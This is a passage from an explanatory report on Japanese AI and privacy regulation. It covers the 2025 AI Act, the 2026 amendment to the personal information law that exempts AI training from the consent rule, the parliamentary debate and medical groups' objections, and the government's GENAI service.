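Observers at the time disagreed about what the warning meant for Japan's policy. Daisuke Tatsuno, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie in Tokyo, was surprised that the PPC had acted publicly while the EU was still debating its AI Act. Tatsuno told a seminar that week that the warning showed the government was determined to regulate generative AI more strictly. Tatsuno thought Japan had moved from a lenient stance towards more disciplined use, to stay in line with the G7's call for "responsible AI".

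The PPC opened its alert by quoting the communiqué from the G7 summit in Hiroshima, which supports Tatsuno's point about the G7. The claim of a turn to stricter control is weaker. The PPC is independent of the cabinet, so its decision is poor evidence of what Kishida's ministers had decided. Ministers had also been attaching privacy conditions to ChatGPT since April, while still looking for ways to use it.

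Mori, the privacy lawyer who had criticised the warning for leaving out ChatGPT's answers, saw little change. Mori told Sakamaki that Japanese politicians seemed "a couple of decades behind" and were clinging to the idea that less regulation is better for innovation. Mori warned that Japan might become isolated, with no AI law in sight. Miyashita, who did not blame politicians in the remarks Sakamaki reports, argued that clear values and rules would help Japanese companies develop new AI services and compete, while a grey area could scare them off.

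Mori's criticism doesn't fit the LDP's white paper well, though it may fit many politicians of the time. Taira's team had predicted the same isolation two months earlier and had proposed studying legislation for serious risks. Miyashita's point about grey areas is a better criticism of the white paper. The team wanted businesses to have enough certainty to try new things, yet its proposals left out the consent rule, one of the greyest areas for anyone training a model on Japanese text.

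Itakura, another privacy lawyer Sakamaki interviewed, suggested that the PPC may have come under pressure to act partly because ChatGPT had become so popular in Japan. If so, the enthusiasm that the LDP shared and encouraged helped lead to the warning.

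## How did the law later change on the point of the warning?

The consent rule did not change for three years after the warning. In July 2026, parliament created an exemption that will let AI developers collect published sensitive information without consent if they meet certain conditions. Japan's first AI statute, passed in 2025, had left the rules on personal information in training data unchanged.

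### The AI Act of 2025

The AI Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, mostly encourages companies and public bodies to develop and use AI. Under Article 7, companies that develop or use AI should try to use it to make their business more efficient and create new industries, and must cooperate with the government's AI policies. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights and gives companies guidance and advice based on what it finds.

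The Act carries no penalties, and the government cannot use it to order a company to change its conduct. Advice under Article 16 is therefore weaker than the PPC's guidance to OpenAI, which the PPC can follow with a recommendation and an order if the company breaks the APPI.

### From proposal to law

The PPC itself proposed relaxing the consent rule. In a policy paper of 5 February 2025, it argued that businesses increasingly needed to pool and analyse their data, and that statistics with no remaining link to particular people were unlikely to harm anyone's rights. It included some AI development in this category.

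The cabinet approved the bill on 7 April 2026, which some accounts wrongly give as the date of enactment. The House of Representatives passed it on 26 May and the House of Councillors on 10 July. The government promulgated it as Act No. 56 on 17 July (Miyake firm newsletter, *個人情報保護法ニュース No.22*, 2026).

The exemption is not yet in force. According to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026), most of the amendment, including the exemption, will take effect on a date the cabinet will choose, no later than 17 July 2028. New and heavier criminal penalties start on 17 January 2027. Until the exemption takes effect, the consent rule that the PPC cited to OpenAI still applies to a company crawling the Japanese web.

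### What a developer will be able to collect

Under the new Article 30-2, a developer can collect published sensitive information without consent on four conditions:

1. **Statistical processing.** The developer must be extracting and analysing elements of a large body of information to find its general trends or characteristics. The result must not be information about an individual, and the work must be of a type that the PPC's rules classify as low-risk (Article 2(13)).
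2. **Published and needed.** The information must be publicly available when the developer collects it, and the developer must need it for the statistical processing.
3. **Disclosure.** The developer must publish its name, a description of the AI development and any other details the PPC requires. It must keep this notice up for as long as it handles the data, and normally announce changes in advance.
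4. **No other use.** The developer may use the data only for the work it has described. It may not pass the data on, except to another business for statistical processing under the separate sharing rules.

Watanabe and colleagues say the disclosure duty continues after training for as long as the developer keeps the data. They also expect tension over how much a notice must reveal, because developers treat their methods as trade secrets.

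The biggest change is that it will no longer matter who published the information. For example, an acquaintance might reveal in a forum post that a woman in Osaka has multiple sclerosis. Under the old rule, a company needs her consent to collect that information. Under the exemption, a developer could copy the post for training without her consent if anyone can read it and the developer meets the other conditions. The developer could not use the post to target her with advertisements for medicines or sell it to an insurer. If the acquaintance had posted only to a closed group of friends, the developer could not collect the information this way because it would not be public.

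The developer would not have to contact the woman, so she might never learn that it had her diagnosis. If she did find out, she could no longer demand erasure on the ground that the developer should have asked for her consent. She would need another ground under Article 35.

How much filtering the developer must still do depends largely on what "need" means. A language model hardly needs one named woman's diagnosis to learn Japanese, but finding every such post among billions of pages is impractical. In a paper of 1 October 2026, the PPC's secretariat said that guidelines would explain the term. Under a test it has already outlined for data sharing, businesses may not share high-risk data if the recipient doesn't need it and removing it is not technically difficult. A similar test for web crawling would bring back much of the filtering that the PPC requested from OpenAI.

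Watanabe (2026), in *個人情報保護法ニュース No.19*, a newsletter on the parliamentary debate, expects the rules to go that way. Watanabe argues that companies should plan to delete sensitive information or make it unidentifiable before training, as the PPC told OpenAI in 2023. That advice is sensible for a cautious client, but it goes further than the law. The government refused to introduce a general requirement to remove such information before training, and the PPC's October list of safeguards mentions only deleting data once it is no longer needed.

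### Sharing unpublished records

A separate route covers unpublished information. A hospital could give the woman's medical record to a company developing diagnostic AI without asking her. Both would have to publish their names and a description of the work, and agree in writing that the hospital was supplying the data only for statistical processing. The company could not use the record for anything else or pass it on.

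The record might still include her name. The government told parliament that much medical data is unstructured, so making every hospital remove names first would be a heavy burden. But a hospital would break the law by carelessly handing over names that were clearly unnecessary and easy to delete. For example, Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister and a former emergency doctor, said researchers don't need the patient's name on scans that follow a pancreatic cancer over time, so the government would require hospitals to remove it.

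Doctors also remain bound by professional secrecy. A health ministry official told parliament that meeting the exemption's conditions would count in a doctor's favour but would not automatically make the disclosure lawful. Hospitals would therefore have to consider each case, which may discourage them from using the exemption until the government issues clearer guidance.

### Models that remember people

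Watanabe and colleagues write that pre-training probably counts as statistical processing, because the developer is trying to capture general patterns of language rather than produce information about particular people. Later stages are less certain, and adapting a model to one person's tastes or behaviour could fall outside the exemption. If a chatbot looks up a web page and repeats its contents, the company needs a different legal basis.

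Language models, however, can memorise parts of their training data. If a user asks about the woman in Osaka and the model gives her diagnosis, it has produced information about an individual, not a general trend. The PPC's October paper describes qualifying work as creating AI models and statistics that are no longer linked to specific people, by a business that also takes steps to prevent anyone from restoring the source data. A model that can reproduce her diagnosis seems not to fit that description, even if its developer never meant it to store facts about her.

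Expert witnesses told parliament that training a foundation model (a large general model on which companies build products such as chatbots) does not anonymise the data, because someone could still extract personal information from the model or work out whether a particular person's data was used in training. The government replied that the exemption requires developers to process personal information until it is no longer about individuals, so the risk of identifying anyone again would be extremely low. This answer assumes that developers will meet the requirement, which the witnesses doubted.

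A very strict reading would make the exemption almost useless for chatbots, since any good chatbot can state facts about politicians and athletes. In non-binding resolutions, the Lower House committee asked the government not to interpret statistical processing so narrowly that the exemption shrank in practice, while the Upper House committee asked for a proper interpretation that also protected people's rights. The Upper House committee also told the government to consider the risk that models might identify people or infer sensitive information about them. The PPC will have to decide how broadly the exemption applies. Its October paper says its rules will specify which kinds of AI development qualify, but does not yet list them.

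### Fines and orders

The amendment gives the PPC its first power to impose fines without a criminal trial. As A&O Shearman explain, five conditions must all be met:

- The company committed one of the listed breaches, such as sharing data unlawfully or breaking the terms of the new exemption.
- It received money or something else of value for the breach, or for stopping it.
- It failed to take reasonable care to prevent the breach.
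- The harm to people's rights was significant.
- More than 1,000 people were affected.

The fine equals what the company received, calculated with a formula that the cabinet has yet to set. For a company that sells a list of patients, that amount is obviously the sale price, but it is harder to determine how much of a chatbot's subscription income comes from misused training data.

The list also leaves out the breach the PPC warned OpenAI about. Acquiring personal information by deceit or other improper means can lead to a fine, but acquiring sensitive information without consent cannot by itself. Oddly, the PPC could therefore fine a developer that used the exemption and then broke its terms, but not one that ignored the exemption and collected the same pages without consent, unless that developer also committed a listed breach.

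Watanabe reports that opposition members criticised this gap. The Communist Party objected even more strongly to the omission of poor data security, which causes many serious leaks. The government answered that security failures range from deliberate to careless, and that the money a company saves by neglecting security is hard to calculate. It called the fines a "small start" and promised to review them. It admitted that it would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no assets in Japan.

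The changes to orders are more useful against a company that breaks the consent rule. Once a company has ignored a recommendation, the PPC will be able to issue an order if serious harm to people's rights is likely, even if it is not yet imminent. It will be able to issue an emergency order when the harm is imminent, whereas the old law requires actual harm. It will also be able to order a company to notify the people affected, and to ask cloud providers and search engines to stop supporting a violation.

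### The votes and the arguments

The LDP and its new coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, needed some opposition support in the Upper House. The table combines accounts from Watanabe's newsletter, Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law* and the Communist Party newspaper *Shimbun Akahata*.

| House | Main parties in favour | Main parties against |
|---|---|---|
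| Representatives, May 2026 | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Centrist Reform Alliance, Sanseito |
| Councillors, July 2026 | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito, Communist Party, Reiwa Shinsengumi, Social Democratic Party |

Komeito, which had governed with the LDP in 2023, was now among the opponents.

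Supporters wanted to make Japan more competitive in AI, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). Their best argument was that developers crawling the web could not obey the old consent rule. The rule was also a problem for companies that wanted to share data. They could anonymise the data instead of seeking consent, but Watanabe and colleagues note that this costs money and removes useful detail.

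The opposition concentrated on medical records. The Centrist Reform Alliance repeatedly demanded that hospitals remove names and addresses before sharing a patient's history. It also pointed out that Japan's special law on medical data already allowed only accredited businesses to handle patients' records for research and development. Under the new exemption, an unaccredited company could obtain such records for AI development, so the general law would be looser than the special one. The government replied that the two laws had different purposes and that requiring accreditation would discourage the use of data. Sanseito objected because it feared for Japan's digital sovereignty and economic security.

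Doctors' groups were worried even before the bill existed. In slides from September 2025, Kimiyuki Nagashima, an executive board member of the Japan Medical Association, warned that the planned exemption would be a "big brake" on reusing medical data. Nagashima argued that reuse depends on public trust. Mistakes in linking people to their insurance records had already slowed adoption of Japan's digital health insurance card. By the summer of 2026, the association was calling the plan "extremely dangerous", according to the monthly magazine *FACTA*.

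Other medical bodies agreed. The Japanese Medical Science Federation and the Japan Association for Medical Informatics sent the PPC's chair a joint letter of concern, *２０２６年 個人情報保護法改正案「統計・AI 例外（第 30 条の 2 第 5 項）」を懸念する意見書* (2026), on 18 June. After the bill passed, the Japan Federation of Democratic Medical Institutions called for an early review and warned that patients who lost trust might avoid treatment or refuse to take part in research.

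These objections are much stronger against sharing hospital records than against web crawling. A patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence, and a hospital can at least try to remove the patient's name or ask for consent. A crawler copies what anyone can already read, and its operator has no practical way to ask for consent. Parliament could have dealt with the problem in the PPC's warning to OpenAI by exempting published information and leaving hospital records under the old rule.

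In May, while the bill was still before parliament, the administrative law scholar Uga understood the reason for the exemption but welcomed the stronger enforcement most. Uga still thought that the PPC should not normally have to make a recommendation before an order, and that opposition from business had left the fines too narrow. A company could neglect security, undercut its competitors and keep the savings even after a leak.

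Uga also regretted that business opposition had blocked a plan to let consumer groups sue. Companies feared a large number of lawsuits, but Uga noted that such groups bring only about five injunction cases a year under existing consumer law. Uga argued that private lawsuits would have helped to catch violations because the PPC has so few staff.

### The LDP's new white paper and GENAI

In the spring of 2026, while parliament was considering the bill, the LDP produced *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026). In it, the party looked back on three years of pursuing "the world's most AI-friendly society" and took credit for proposing what became the AI Act. But it called the Act a starting point and wanted to replace the debate over "more or less regulation" with "designing trust".

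The party means by this combining rules with technical checks, such as testing and auditing models, and with better public understanding of AI. In an overview dated April 2026, it proposed stronger enforcement of Article 16 and more capacity for the government's AI Safety Institute to evaluate models. It also argued that Japan should stop waiting for a serious accident before drafting legislation. This clearly departs from the government's 2021 view that general AI rules were unnecessary, although the party did not set out new penalties in the overview.

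By 2026, the party was also discussing privacy law as an obstacle. Its 2023 draft did not name the APPI, but the 2026 white paper lists concerns about the Act among the reasons companies find it hard to use data to train robots.

The white paper also called for wider use of GENAI (源内), the government's own AI service. The Digital Agency started it in May 2025 for its own staff. By 29 May 2026 about 100,000 officials had access, according to an agency progress report, and by September it was open to 180,000 across all ministries. These figures don't measure how many officials actually use it. GENAI offers more than 40 applications, including tools for searching past parliamentary answers, checking official prose and sorting public comments. The agency is also developing one to draft answers for parliament, an idea from the LDP's 2023 white paper.

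OpenAI has no visible role in GENAI. In October 2025 the Digital Agency announced that it would give its employees access to OpenAI's models and consider developing an application with the company, The Japan Times reported. But the agency's May 2026 list of models available to officials for general chat includes only Anthropic's Claude models and Amazon's Nova Lite. The agency has also contracted five Japanese companies, including NTT Data, SoftBank and Fujitsu, to supply models for trials, and plans to buy domestic models for regular use from 2027.

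According to the agency's September presentation, its contracts must bar suppliers from training on officials' prompts or the models' outputs, and the models must run on government-approved cloud services in Japan. These contract terms address one of the main conditions the PPC set in 2023 for official use of ChatGPT. The PPC's staff have had access to GENAI since April 2026.
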